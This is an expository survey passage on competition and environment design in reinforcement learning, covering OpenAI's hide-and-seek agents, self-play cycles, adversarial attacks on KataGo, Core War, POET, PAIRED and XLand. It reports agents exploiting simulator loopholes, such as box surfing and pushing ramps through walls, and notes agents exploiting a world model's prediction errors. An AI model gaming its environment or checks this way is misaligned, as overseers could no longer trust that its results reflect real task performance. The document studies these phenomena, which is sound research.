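Baker and colleagues also gave the value function, the second network that predicts future reward, the positions of all agents and objects, including those the agent itself could not see. Without this extra information, the agents' strategies stopped advancing at stage 3. A hider inside a shelter can't see a seeker approaching with a ramp, so a value function with the same limited view would not predict the sudden fall in reward, and training might attribute the fall to whatever the hider had just done. The value function is used only during training,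 so the extra information affects how the agents learn but isn't available to them when they play afterwards.

These results mean that observing only a few stages does not show that an environment can produce no more. Anyone who had trained only with small batches might have concluded that hide-and-seek could lead to shelters and perhaps ramps, but nothing further.

Scale also made the experiment hard to repeat. Even with large batches, training took 34 hours to reach ramp defence. Shacklett and colleagues later rewrote the game to run on a single graphics processor at 1.9 million steps per second, about 270 times as fast as the original code on a desktop processor. They estimate that all the stages would take about a day and a half at this speed. The original simulator on that desktop processor would take 40 days just to reach the first shelters and ramps. They base this estimate on preliminary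 training experiments, not a full run.

Kamal, Niazi and Afzal's (2023) replication, *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, adds little. The agents can fly, so the researchers left out the ramps and treated flying up through a window as equivalent to using one. They also trained hiders on four levels of increasing difficulty and rewarded them for closing doors and windows, which directly rewarded building a shelter. They report that shelters appeared after 2.3 million steps instead of 25 million, but the original figure is in episodes, and 25 million episodes are about 6 billion steps. Hiders trained without the designed levels learned only to run away, but they had just 3.3 million steps of training.

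### What the researchers did not expect

Baker and colleagues had thought that ramp defence would be the last stage, because locking the ramps at the edge of the play area seemed to leave the seekers with no tools. They had overlooked that an agent moves by applying a force to itself, which it can do in the simulator even when it isn't touching the ground. A seeker standing on a box can therefore grab it and push itself forward, taking the box along.

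OpenAI writes that the agents found strategies "we did not know our environment supported". The last two stages both depend on one detail of the movement code, which lets agents push themselves even when they are off the ground. Without it, the seekers could not have surfed, and the hiders would have had no reason to lock their spare boxes. Competition gave the seekers a reason to find the trick, but the bare environment already allowed it.

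Earlier versions of the game had other loopholes of this kind. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour by AI systems, describes a version in which the floor had no boundary. The hiders learned to pick up a movable wall and run backwards forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. This always won, and the researchers had to add outer walls and the penalty for leaving the play area before anything more interesting could develop. Some hiders also found that a ramp pushed into a corner at the right angle would pass through the simulated wall and out of the game. This had the same effect as locking the ramp, but would be impossible with real objects.

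The endless run shows that a loophole can end an autocurriculum. The seekers could not counter the hiders' strategy, so neither side had anything further to learn. Box surfing was also a loophole, but it extended the autocurriculum because the hiders could still respond to it.

Baker and colleagues also tried variants of the game with food. In one, the hiders had to protect the food from the seekers. The researchers hoped the hiders would build a large fort around it, but the hiders used the boxes to trap the seekers instead. This protected the food just as well and probably took less building. The agents had again learned to use objects as tools, but not in the way the designers expected, so predictions of an agent's behaviour from its environment can be wrong.

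### Curiosity instead of an opponent

Even without an opponent, an agent might discover what the boxes and ramps make possible. Researchers have tried to encourage this with intrinsic motivation, which rewards the agent for exploring rather than for achieving a particular goal. A common version counts the agent's visits to each state, N, and gives a bonus of 1/√N, so the hundredth visit to a state earns a tenth as much reward as the first.

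OpenAI's researchers trained agents in the hide-and-seek world with a reward based on such counts. The result depended on what a state included. When a state included only the boxes' positions on the floor, the agents could earn a bonus only by moving boxes to new places, and they did so in a seemingly undirected way. When a state included everything that the hide-and-seek agents could observe, they had less and less meaningful interaction with the objects. With so much detail, almost any movement leads to a state that is new to the agent, so it has no particular reason to touch a box.

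An agent trained on the video game Pokémon Red had a similar problem, according to Dharna and colleagues. Its designer, Whidden, rewarded it for reaching screens unlike those it had already seen, hoping that it would explore the map. The agent left the first building but then stayed in the starting town, where moving water, flowers and people kept producing new screens. It began to explore the rest of the map after Whidden raised the threshold for what counted as new.

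Competing against an opponent avoids this trap because only some differences then matter. The angle of a box matters to a hider only if it leaves a gap that a seeker can see through. Baker and colleagues conclude that competition may scale better than intrinsic motivation as environments become more complex, and that it leads to skills more relevant to people.

The comparison has the same weakness as the one by Rho and colleagues. The curious agents had no task, so the difference could come from having a goal rather than an opponent. An agent trained alone to build a shelter around an object, for example, would also have had a reason to use the boxes purposefully, though a designer would have had to write the reward for building it.

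### Skills that stayed in the game

Baker and colleagues devised five single-agent tests to measure progress without relying on watching videos. They trained three kinds of network on each test: one that had learned to play hide-and-seek, one that had learned from the curiosity reward, and one that started from random weights. If hide-and-seek had taught general skills, the first network should have learned the tests faster or scored higher than the other two.

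| Test | What the agent has to do | Result for the hide-and-seek agent |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch objects move out of sight and report how many went each way | Slightly worse than the curious agent |
| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the starting place | Slightly better than both others |
| Sequential lock | Lock several boxes in an order it has to discover | Slightly better than both others |
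| Construction from a blueprint | Move boxes onto marked places | Slightly better than both others |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as the untrained network, but slower to learn |

The last result is the most informative because the agent had already spent hundreds of millions of episodes building shelters. It had learned to surround itself with boxes before the seekers started looking, but this gave it no advantage in surrounding something else. OpenAI attributes the mixed results to skills that are "entangled and difficult to fine-tune". In other words, the network had no separate ability to place a box precisely that further training could easily adapt to a new purpose.

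Baker and colleagues think that where the hide-and-seek agent did better, it reused its way of representing what it saw, such as the positions of objects and walls, rather than its skills. This is a more modest kind of transfer than the wrestler's ability to withstand wind. It also limits what we can conclude from the six stages about the requirement claim, because the agents became highly capable at hide-and-seek in a fairly simple world but not at other tasks with the same boxes.

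In a recent version of the experiment, transfer goes in the other direction, with agents bringing knowledge into the game. *AgentGarten* (Chi, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses a pretrained model that sees only images of the scene and plays by writing short programs. One agent hides, then another seeks. After each round of five games, each side reviews what went wrong and writes down lessons for the next round. The hiders built a shelter by round 4, and the seekers used a ramp to climb over a wall by round 10, after at most 50 games.

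The 2019 agents needed about 100 million episodes to reach the same point, but Chi and colleagues warn against using this comparison to measure relative efficiency. Their agents already knew what ramps are for, had only to work out how to place one, and may well have seen descriptions of the 2019 experiment in their training data. Chi and colleagues still write that what an agent can learn "is bounded by the environment it practices in". Their own result shows that this can't be a limit on what an agent can do there, because the idea of using a ramp came from pretraining and the environment determined only whether it would work.

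### The end of the sequence

After the sixth stage, the hiders lock away whatever the seekers could climb or ride, and the seekers have nothing left to try. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the environment's strategy space is "inherently bounded" and that the agents are unlikely to go beyond the six stages unless someone changes the environment. This prediction could be wrong, as was their earlier expectation that the sequence would end at the fourth stage.

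If they are right, the 2017 exception needs a qualification. Competition produced far more behaviour in a simple world than its designers had deliberately put there, which supports what Bansal and colleagues wrote about behaviour. But the opponents only pushed each other to find possibilities that the world already had, and when those ran out, learning opponents were no longer enough to produce new strategies. Baker and colleagues suggest that self-play with simple rules could lead to open-ended growth in complexity if the environment is complex enough. That condition makes the bare environment part of the explanation again, although in 2017 competition had seemed to make its complexity unimportant.

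Unlike the limit on description length, this limit depends on how many useful replies the environment allows. A short set of rules can allow a great many, as in Go. But once a hider is behind locked boxes and every ramp and spare box is locked too, the seekers have few useful replies left. The hider is then closer to the player who places stones alone and has already found the line along the edge.

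## Why competition stops producing new skills

Hide-and-seek probably stopped at six stages because the seekers had no useful replies left. But competition can also stall in games where agents still have a lot to learn. Agents may cycle through strategies that each beat the previous one, without improving overall. They may also keep a serious weakness for years because no training opponent ever attacks it.

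### Opponents that go round in circles

Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest game with this problem. Suppose an agent always learns the best reply to the latest version of itself. If it starts with rock, it moves on to paper, then scissors, then back to rock. Each version beats the previous one every time, so the win rates look excellent, but the fourth version is identical to the first.

The agent can instead reply to the average of all its past versions, a method known as fictitious play. Let R, P and S be the number of past versions that play rock, paper and scissors. With one point for a win and minus one for a loss, the agent's total score against all of them would be

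- S − P if it plays rock,
- R − S if it plays paper,
- P − R if it plays scissors.

It picks the move with the highest score and, if two are equal, switches to the one it did not play last. After its first rock, it plays paper twice and scissors three times, then repeats a cycle of three rocks, three papers and three scissors. The counts of rock, paper and scissors are 4, 5 and 6 after 15 rounds, and 331, 332 and 333 after 996. Its average play approaches one third of each move, a mixture that no opponent can beat in the long run.

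The agent that answers only its latest version also plays each move a third of the time, but this matches the unbeatable mixture only by coincidence. If a win with rock earned two points and cost the loser two, that agent would cycle through the moves exactly as before. The unbeatable mixture would then be a quarter rock, half paper and a quarter scissors, and fictitious play would approach it. In both games, the latest version still plays one predictable move. Only the whole collection of versions is hard to beat, so the training program has to keep the old ones.

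Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, explain when self-play can be expected to work. In a transitive game, every agent has a rating f, and the result of v against w is the difference f(v) − f(w), so an agent that beats the latest version also beats all the earlier ones. In a cyclic game, every agent's losses to some opponents cancel out its wins against others. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any game of the type they study is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. Self-play relies on the transitive part, because beating one opponent implies progress against the rest only in that part.

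One of their test games, Colonel Blotto, is strongly cyclic. Each player divides ten coins among three areas. The player with more coins in an area wins it, and whoever wins more areas wins the game. A 4-3-3 split beats 6-2-2, which beats 5-5-0, which beats 4-3-3.

With equal training budgets, self-play did worse in this game than three methods that kept a population of agents. The best of them trained each strong agent only against opponents that it already beat or drew with. Training against opponents that win reduces variety, since training rock to cope with paper makes it more like scissors. The comparison was somewhat unfair to self-play because it counted only the final agent. When Balduzzi and colleagues counted all the versions that self-play had produced, it slightly outperformed the other two population methods in Blotto, but it still came last in a second game.

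Balduzzi and colleagues also use the table of results between agents to measure complexity, by counting how many numbers per agent are needed to describe the table. A transitive game needs only one, the agent's rating. Rock-paper-scissors needs two, and a cycle of 101 agents, each of which beats the next and draws with the rest, needs 100. By this measure, a group of agents can become more complex without any of them becoming more capable, so a growing variety of strategies isn't evidence of growing skill.

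### Where the cycles are

Self-play would never have produced a strong Go player if Go were like rock-paper-scissors, where strategies only beat one another in cycles. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) suggests that the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents the number of strategies at that level that beat one another in cycles. The top is narrow at the bottom, where players lose to almost everyone, widest at middling skill, and narrow again at the highest skill.

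The middle can be extremely wide. Czarnecki and colleagues prove this by constructing strategies in which the players first identify themselves. In Go, each player can use the stones on its own half of the board to spell out a number. Both players then look up the two numbers in a table built into their strategies, and the player listed as the loser resigns or plays to lose. The table can contain any pattern of results, including a single enormous cycle. Half a board can encode at least 1,000 bits, so Go has a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Ten sentences of rules therefore allow a vast range of behaviour, nearly all of it useless for winning.

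To look for the shape in practice, the researchers created about 1,000 players for each of a range of games, including some that tried to lose. They made most of the players by running search programs with different search depths and random seeds. In all nine real games, including Connect Four and Go on a 3×3 board, most of the cycling was among players of middling skill. Blotto did not have this shape, because its players need to mix more and more strategies as they improve.

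Czarnecki and colleagues then simulated training with populations of different sizes, starting with the weakest players and repeatedly replacing the oldest member with the weakest player that beat the population on average. Small populations got stuck in a cycle. Larger ones got stronger first, and above a critical size, training reached the best players in almost every experiment. In an artificial game made only of cycles, no population was large enough to avoid getting stuck.

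A population of opponents helps because it prevents an agent from winning just by switching styles. An agent that has to beat only rock can switch to paper without becoming more skilled. If the population already contains every style at a given skill level, an agent must reach a higher level to beat them all. The population must therefore be varied as well as large. According to *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (2021), a method that fails to find varied strategies gets trapped in a local cycle that opponents can easily exploit.

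Bansal and colleagues trained their wrestlers against past versions of their opponents. This creates a population with little extra computation, but all its members descend from the same agent. For AlphaStar, its program for the video game StarCraft II, DeepMind also trained additional agents, called exploiters, to find weaknesses in the main ones.

### Weaknesses that self-play never tests

Agents that learn by playing against each other may never try a strategy that would defeat them. The simulated runner that fell over when it saw a blocker lying on the ground had this problem, but it was not very capable, and more skill might have fixed it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested whether it would in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), using KataGo, a freely available Go program that learns by self-play and is far stronger than any human professional.

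An attacker learned by playing games against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could look up which move KataGo's network favoured in any position. When searching ahead, the attacker used this to predict KataGo's replies. It started with random weights and played early versions of KataGo before facing stronger ones.

The first attacker led KataGo to pass too early when KataGo played without search. The attacker then passed too, ending the game ahead on points. The researchers blocked this trick by forbidding KataGo to pass while it could still affect the result. They then trained a second attacker with about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

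The second attacker won 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning is typically above 99%, and it often drops sharply only one move before the capture. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which would take over an hour on a powerful home computer, the attacker won 72% of 50 games.

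The attacker plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from its games and won more than 90% of the time against a highly ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start.

Amateurs therefore beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. Wang and colleagues point out that this conflicts with the idea that cycles largely disappear at high levels of skill. Czarnecki and colleagues' sampling would probably have missed this cycle. The cycle runs from the top of the skill range almost to the bottom, and ordinary search programs are unlikely to include a weak player that specialises in beating one strong opponent. They did warn that training might find weak strategies that happen to beat a given set of agents.

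KataGo's developer gives a likely explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about later attacks. Fights over ring-shaped groups vary enormously but are rare in self-play, so the network has too little experience to learn them, and what it learns from ordinary fights doesn't carry over well enough. The rules of Go allow for the skill, and people can learn it, but self-play rarely rewards the network for learning it.

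### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which such an attack was under way. This soon stopped the original attacker. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games against the improved KataGo playing at a superhuman setting.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs. They attacked later KataGo networks that had trained on more of these special positions. They also put KataGo through nine rounds in which it learned to beat an attacker and the attacker then learned to beat the improved version. Finally, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case the original type was to blame. They then trained fresh attackers against each defence:

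| Defended program | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All four attackers captured ring-shaped groups. Another attacker won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network with a different trick. KataGo gave away two stones, then could not recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. This attacker was much less effective when KataGo searched more deeply.

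With a moderate amount of search, each improved version of the program from the nine-round defence usually beat every earlier attacker. But a new attacker won 81% of games against the defended program when that program examined 512 positions per move. This attacker was trained separately, with less than 5% of the computation used for the defended program. It won only 4% of games when the program examined 4,096 positions per move, so the defence had made the program harder to beat but not safe.

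People see only minor differences between the successful attacks and find them all about equally easy to stop. The network had apparently learned to counter particular versions of the attack but not the general principle. Since changing the type of network did not remove the weakness, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. An agent that only plays an equally strong copy of itself, which reasons in the same way, has little reason to explore unusual positions.

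Learning to defend against a fixed attack took little computation, so training against a large enough collection of attacks might work. Finding the attacks was the bottleneck, taking 18 times as much computation as learning to defend against them. Population methods might discover such attacks automatically, but nobody had shown this for Go at full scale.

KataGo has continued to improve in ordinary play. By mid-2026, its training page listed more than 95 million training games and stronger networks from that March and April. The project rates each network by playing it against a variety of others "to avoid rock-paper-scissors". This makes the ratings less sensitive to cycles, but games between KataGo networks can't reveal a weakness that all of them share.

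The project's release notes from July 2024 to May 2026, ending with *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), list no fix for ring-shaped groups. An optional feature from October 2025 addresses blind spots during analysis by letting KataGo use what it found in one line of play when the user returns to an earlier position. There appear to be no published attacks on the networks of 2025 and 2026, so it is unknown whether they still have the weakness with ring-shaped groups.

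### When the game has little left to teach

Through self-play, an agent can in principle learn to play a small game perfectly. Connect Four on a board with two columns and eight rows has only about 13,300 possible positions (Kiourt, Kalles and Kanellopoulos, 2018, *How game complexity affects the playing behavior of synthetic agents*). An agent could store the best move for each, and then no opponent could teach it to play better.

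Some training methods stop producing new skills before agents have learned everything useful in a game. Balduzzi and colleagues describe one that trains each new agent to beat a mixture of existing agents, chosen so that no agent in the population can beat it on average. In rock-paper-scissors, once the population contains all three moves, no new agent can beat this mixture, so training stops making progress. Agents may still have useful skills to learn, such as taking better advantage of a predictable opponent.

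*Neural MMO* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2019) studied how competition affects learning in a larger world, modelled on online role-playing games. Agents move around a map, looking for food and water. They use up one unit of each at every step and start losing health when either runs out. A forest tile provides food once and then has a 2.5% chance of growing back at each step. Agents can also attack one another and steal supplies. An agent's only reward is one point for each step it survives.

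A lone agent survives easily, but when other agents eat the nearby food, it has to search farther away or fight. The researchers trained populations with a maximum of 16, 32, 64 or 128 agents, then put populations from different runs into the same world. Agents from larger populations always survived longer.

These tournaments don't separate the effect of having more agents from that of having more species. The smallest population had one species, meaning that all its agents shared a single network, while the largest had eight. Suarez and colleagues therefore also varied the number of agents and the number of species separately on a fixed map. Adding agents led the population to explore more of the map, while adding species led each species to keep to its own region. A single species learned one long route, whereas eight species learned many shorter ones. More competition made the species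 differ from one another but did not make each of them explore more widely.

When the map changed from world to world, populations of every size explored well, but the smaller ones still did worse in tournaments, so wider exploration can't fully explain the advantage of large populations. Suarez and colleagues think the harder problem was learning policies that still worked under heavier competition.

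They conclude that competition is "a curriculum magnifier, not a curriculum in and of itself". Rivals can increase the pressure to learn, but the environment must offer something to learn. Igor Mordatch worked on both this paper and the 2017 one, which had emphasised how much competition could produce in a simple environment. The newer paper supports its conclusion mainly by analogy, for example with the greater variety of life in jungles than in deserts. Its experiments varied the competitors much more than the environment. The hide-and-seek runs without walls, which reached fewer stages, are better evidence.

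### An arms race between programs

Core War, a programming game from 1984, offers much more room for new strategies. Two or more short programs, called warriors, run in the same computer memory, and the last one running wins. A warrior can overwrite its opponents' instructions, copy itself elsewhere in memory, or search for opponents before attacking. The game's language can in principle express any computation.

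In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write the warriors. In each round, the model repeatedly modified existing programs, and the researchers selected a new champion based on its performance against the previous champions, which stayed unchanged. To avoid settling on one idea too early, they kept the best program of each of many types, defined by memory use and the number of processes started.

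For comparison, they first evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 programs written by people. Of these programs, 96% lost to or drew with at least one evolved warrior, but a typical warrior beat or drew with only 28% of them. Like KataGo, these warriors were much better against the opponent they had trained on than against unfamiliar ones.

The arms race reduced this problem. Over 96 runs, each with a different starting program, later champions won or drew against a growing share of human-written programs they had not trained against. This happened even when each champion had to beat only the previous one. Keeping all earlier champions as opponents, up to ten, reduced the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles by 77%.

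The champions' results against each human-written program also became more alike, although their code remained as varied as before. Kumar and colleagues compare this to the independent evolution of eyes in different animals. The convergence was weak and showed up only when they combined many runs. Some of it may follow from the champions' greater generality, because two programs that beat nearly every opponent must have similar results, even if they win in different ways. The arms race therefore produced better all-round programs, but there is no sign that it produced an ever-growing variety of behaviour.

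Champions changed less and less from one round to the next. The training method itself reduces the pressure to change. In the second round, the newest champion is one of two opponents, but by the tenth it is one of ten, so each round's task is more like the last. The slowdown therefore doesn't mean that Core War had run out of strategies. Kumar and colleagues suggest letting many warriors evolve at the same time, which would keep the older opponents changing too.

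## Generating the environment along with the agent

In Go, hide-and-seek and Core War, the opponents change during training but the rest of the environment stays the same. Once the agent can learn nothing more from it, someone has to change or replace it. Researchers have therefore written programs that generate new environments while the agent learns and try to match the difficulty to what the agent can already do.

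### Obstacle courses that change with the walkers

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) applied this idea to simulated two-legged walkers in a two-dimensional world. A small network controls each walker's four leg joints. The walker earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. It solves an obstacle course by reaching the end with at least 230 points.

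Eight numbers describe each course: the smallest and largest stump height, gap width and step height, the number of steps, and the roughness of the ground. These numbers are the course's encoding, and a random seed fixes the exact layout. POET starts with one flat course and one untrained walker, then repeats three steps:

1. It creates new courses by slightly changing the encodings of existing ones, for example by making the tallest stumps 0.2 units taller. It does this only for courses on which the walker already scores at least 200. It then tries out a walker on each new course and discards the course if the score is below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy). Among the rest, it prefers courses unlike any it has produced before. When there are too many courses, it retires the oldest.
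2. It trains each walker on its own course. The learning algorithm tests 512 slightly altered versions of the walker's network and moves the weights towards the versions that scored well.
3. At regular intervals, it tries the walkers on one another's courses. If a visiting walker does better than the one already there, a copy of the visitor takes over the course.

The third step sometimes helped in ways that would have been hard to plan. In one run, a walker on flat ground learned to move forward on its knees. POET put a copy on a new course with small stumps, where it stumbled until it learned to stand up and jump. The upright walker then replaced the kneeling one on the flat course and eventually scored 349 there. With the same amount of training, the kneeling walker reached 309 and never stood up. When the researchers switched off these transfers, POET solved no courses in the hardest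 category, which combines high stumps, wide gaps and very rough ground.

### Training on the hardest courses directly

Wang and colleagues tested whether the walkers needed the other courses by training new walkers from scratch on three difficult courses that POET had created and solved. They used the same learning algorithm and ran it five times on each course. The best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, far below the 230 needed to solve a course. The walkers moved forward and then stopped at an obstacle, because standing still avoids the penalty for falling.

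The new walkers might have failed only because they had no easy start. To test this, the researchers tried a simple curriculum that began with flat ground and enlarged the obstacles in small steps until they matched the target course. They gave it as much computation as POET had spent on the target and its ancestors. The curriculum often worked for the easier targets but not for the harder ones.

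The tests favour POET in one respect, because every target was a course it had already solved. POET cannot aim at a particular course, and it might do worse on targets that somebody else chose. But the tests show that a demanding environment may not be enough to produce a capable agent, even when the agent's body and network could handle the task. The walkers also needed suitable experience on other courses, and it would have been hard to predict which ones.

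### Counting new problems

POET's encoding has a maximum value for every kind of obstacle, so Wang and colleagues expected that the system could eventually "max out" the difficulty. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced the encoding's eight numbers with a small network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. Random changes can add nodes and connections to this network, so the ground can become increasingly intricate.

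They also introduced a measure of progress, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. A course counts if it was neither too hard nor too easy for the walkers the run had produced so far, and a walker later solved it.

The original POET's count levelled off after about 20,000 rounds. Enhanced POET's count was still rising after 60,000, although slightly more slowly in the second half. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the encoding, but Enhanced POET also had a new measure of novelty and a stricter rule for transfers, either of which could have contributed. When the researchers tested those two changes separately with the old encoding, the courses were about as varied and difficult as before. Only the amount of computation changed, rising by 82% with the new novelty measure and falling by 20% with the stricter transfer rule. The encoding is therefore the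 most likely explanation.

The count measures how many new problems a system has produced and solved, not how complex or capable any one agent has become. Enhanced POET's walkers tended to specialise in particular courses, so a rising count may reflect a growing number of specialists. Wang and colleagues also expect Enhanced POET to stop making progress eventually, when it can no longer invent a new course that the walker's body could physically cross.

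### A designer rewarded by regret

POET creates courses at random and filters them. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, instead trained a network to design environments. In their main test, the network placed an agent, a goal and blocks on a grid. Blocks placed at random rarely form walls, so the agent learns little about mazes. A designer rewarded for the agent's failures can make the task impossible by walling in the goal.

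Their method, PAIRED, adds a second agent that attempts the same mazes as the learner. The designer's reward is the regret,

regret = U(second agent) − U(learner),

where U is an agent's return, the total reward it collects in that maze. The second agent also trains to increase the regret, and the learner trains to reduce it.

Suppose an agent that reaches the goal earns 100 points minus one for each step, and an agent that fails earns nothing. The designer could choose among these mazes:

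| Maze | Second agent's return | Learner's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, 5 steps to the goal | 95 | 95 | 0 |
| Learnable, 20 steps | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Harder, 45 steps | 55 | 0 | 55 |
| Impossible, goal walled in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The designer gets the most reward from the 20-step maze. It gets none from the easy maze, which both agents solve, or from the impossible one, which neither can. The 45-step maze gives less reward than the 20-step maze because even a successful agent collects fewer points there. A designer rewarded for regret therefore does best by choosing the easiest maze that the learner can't yet solve. Once the learner solves the 20-step maze as quickly as the second agent, regret on that maze falls to zero and the 45-step maze becomes the best choice. A designer rewarded only for the learner's failures would have no reason to prefer the 20-step or 45-step maze to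 the impossible one.

Regret is defined by comparing the learner with the best possible agent, but PAIRED uses the second agent as a substitute for the best one. If the second agent also failed the 45-step maze, the estimated regret would be zero and the designer could not distinguish that maze from an impossible one. PAIRED can therefore find useful mazes only among those the second agent can already solve.

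Dennis and colleagues tested the learners on human-designed mazes. In Labyrinth, PAIRED's learner reached the goal in 40% of attempts, compared with 10% for a learner trained with the failure-seeking designer and 0% for one trained on random grids. In another maze, PAIRED's learner succeeded in 18% of attempts and the other two never did. PAIRED helped, but its learner still failed most attempts in both mazes.

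Later methods often do without the second agent. According to *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026), PLR returns to earlier levels from which the agent seems likely to learn most, and ACCEL edits such levels to make new ones. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) explains that regret cannot be calculated exactly in complex environments because the best policy is unknown, so these methods estimate it. The paper instead uses a simpler score that favours levels the agent solves on some attempts but not others.

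Generating many levels and testing agents on them takes a lot of computation. To reduce this, Li, Tio and Varakantham (2026), in *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning*, give the designer a summary of the learner's abilities. They report better results than earlier methods, with fewer exchanges between designer and learner. An adaptive designer also makes the training data less stable. The data already shift as the agent's behaviour changes, and *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) points out that the changing choice of levels adds a second shift.

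Researchers also haven't settled how much the adaptation itself contributes. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (2026) raises the possibility that agents benefit mainly from starting with easy levels. It compares PAIRED and its successors with several forms of random generation, using simulated four-legged robots. An easy start was not enough for POET's hardest courses, but POET also moved walkers between courses, which most of these methods don't do.

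### A generator for tasks as well as terrain

DeepMind's XLand varies the task as well as the environment, whereas POET's walkers always have to move forward and PAIRED's agents always have to reach a goal. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand as a three-dimensional world with ramps, platforms and a few kinds of object, for up to three players. A program generates the layout, and a small formal language expresses each player's goal, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. A world of nine by nine tiles has more than 10^16 possible layouts, and the language allows more than 10^37 different two-player games.

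Most tasks generated at random are too easy or too hard to be useful. The training program therefore runs the agent and a player that acts at random ten times each on every new task. It keeps the task if the random player does badly and the agent usually beats the random player but rarely gets a high score. Without this filter, the score that the agent exceeded on 90% of the test tasks was about 65% lower.

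The final agent earned some reward on every test task that a person could solve, though it only had to satisfy its goal for a moment to do so. It also played hide-and-seek and capture the flag without having trained on either. On a selection of hand-designed tasks, it collected 39% of the theoretical maximum reward, and 77% after another 30 minutes of training on each task. Agents trained from scratch for 30 minutes collected 9%.

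Some of the agent's failures reflect the worlds it trained in. The generator never produced a pit without a way out, and when the researchers placed one between the agent and an object it had to reach, the agent fell in and stayed there. But the agent could also handle some situations it hadn't met in training. The generator always made the upper floors accessible. In one test without a ramp, the agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up it. It failed at tasks that required several such ramps.

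In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind extended XLand to more than 10^40 possible tasks by adding rules for how objects react. For example, bringing a yellow sphere close to a black cube might replace both with a purple cube. The rules are sometimes hidden, so the agent, AdA, has to experiment. It gets several attempts at each task and remembers the earlier ones. On 30 hand-designed tasks, AdA improved from one attempt to the next about as quickly as human players.

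Greater variety in training improved AdA's performance on unfamiliar tasks. Agents trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks did better than agents trained on a pool of 200 million, and the difference was greater for the larger of two networks. Both pools contained tasks from XLand, so the agents with the larger pool had seen more of what the same rules could produce, and a longer description of the environment can't explain their better performance.

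DeepMind also compared two sets of tasks that were equal in size but differed in complexity, and found that low complexity could limit how much agents gained from a larger network. This supports a version of the requirement claim, that a larger network needs a more complex environment to be worth having. However, each group of agents was tested on tasks from its own set, so the tests differed as well as the training.

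AdA still failed at a few tasks that people could solve. One required the player to use an object as a tool to move another, a situation that is extremely rare in XLand. So even a space of 10^40 tasks can give an agent almost no practice at something people find easy.

### Worlds written as code and worlds learned from data

Some newer systems describe environments in program code instead of a fixed list of parameters. *SPADE* (2026) places its executable environments in a line of work that began with POET, and cites an argument that such systems plateau once they exhaust their environment's parameters. In *AgentGarten*, where agents learned hide-and-seek in a few rounds, people or programs can add new worlds by writing code, so the worlds can grow in number and difficulty along with the agents.

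Another approach is to train a world model, here a network that predicts what an agent will observe after each action, and use it as the environment. The survey *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (2026) calls Google's Genie models a milestone. They generate scenes that a user can move through in real time, at up to 24 frames per second, for about a minute or more.

To train an agent, a world must provide rewards, a way to restart, and a way to repeat the same situation. A world that a person can explore may lack these. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) finds that few world models support the whole process. DIAMOND is one that does. It predicts the reward and the end of each episode as well as the next image, so an agent can train entirely inside it.

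An agent trained in a world model may also learn to exploit the model's prediction errors, using tricks that, like box surfing, work nowhere else. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists overfitting to an imperfect substitute for the real environment as an open problem. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) tests for this by training a robot's policy inside a world model and then measuring its performance in the simulator that the model imitates. A policy that does well only in the model has learned the wrong behaviour.

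### What a generator cannot produce

Generating environments doesn't remove the formal limit on the agent's description length, because the generator is itself an input to the training run. In practice, the range of worlds the generator can produce is the more important limit. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) describes the usual set-up as a fixed space of parameters in which each setting gives one level. Training can search that space for useful levels but can't add to it.

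Even a very flexible encoding rules out many environments. In theory, the network in Enhanced POET can produce any landscape, but it gives only one height for each position, so a course can never include a tunnel or an overhang, let alone a door that opens when the walker pushes it. PAIRED's designer can arrange blocks into any maze that fits on its grid, but it can't add a key or a second floor.

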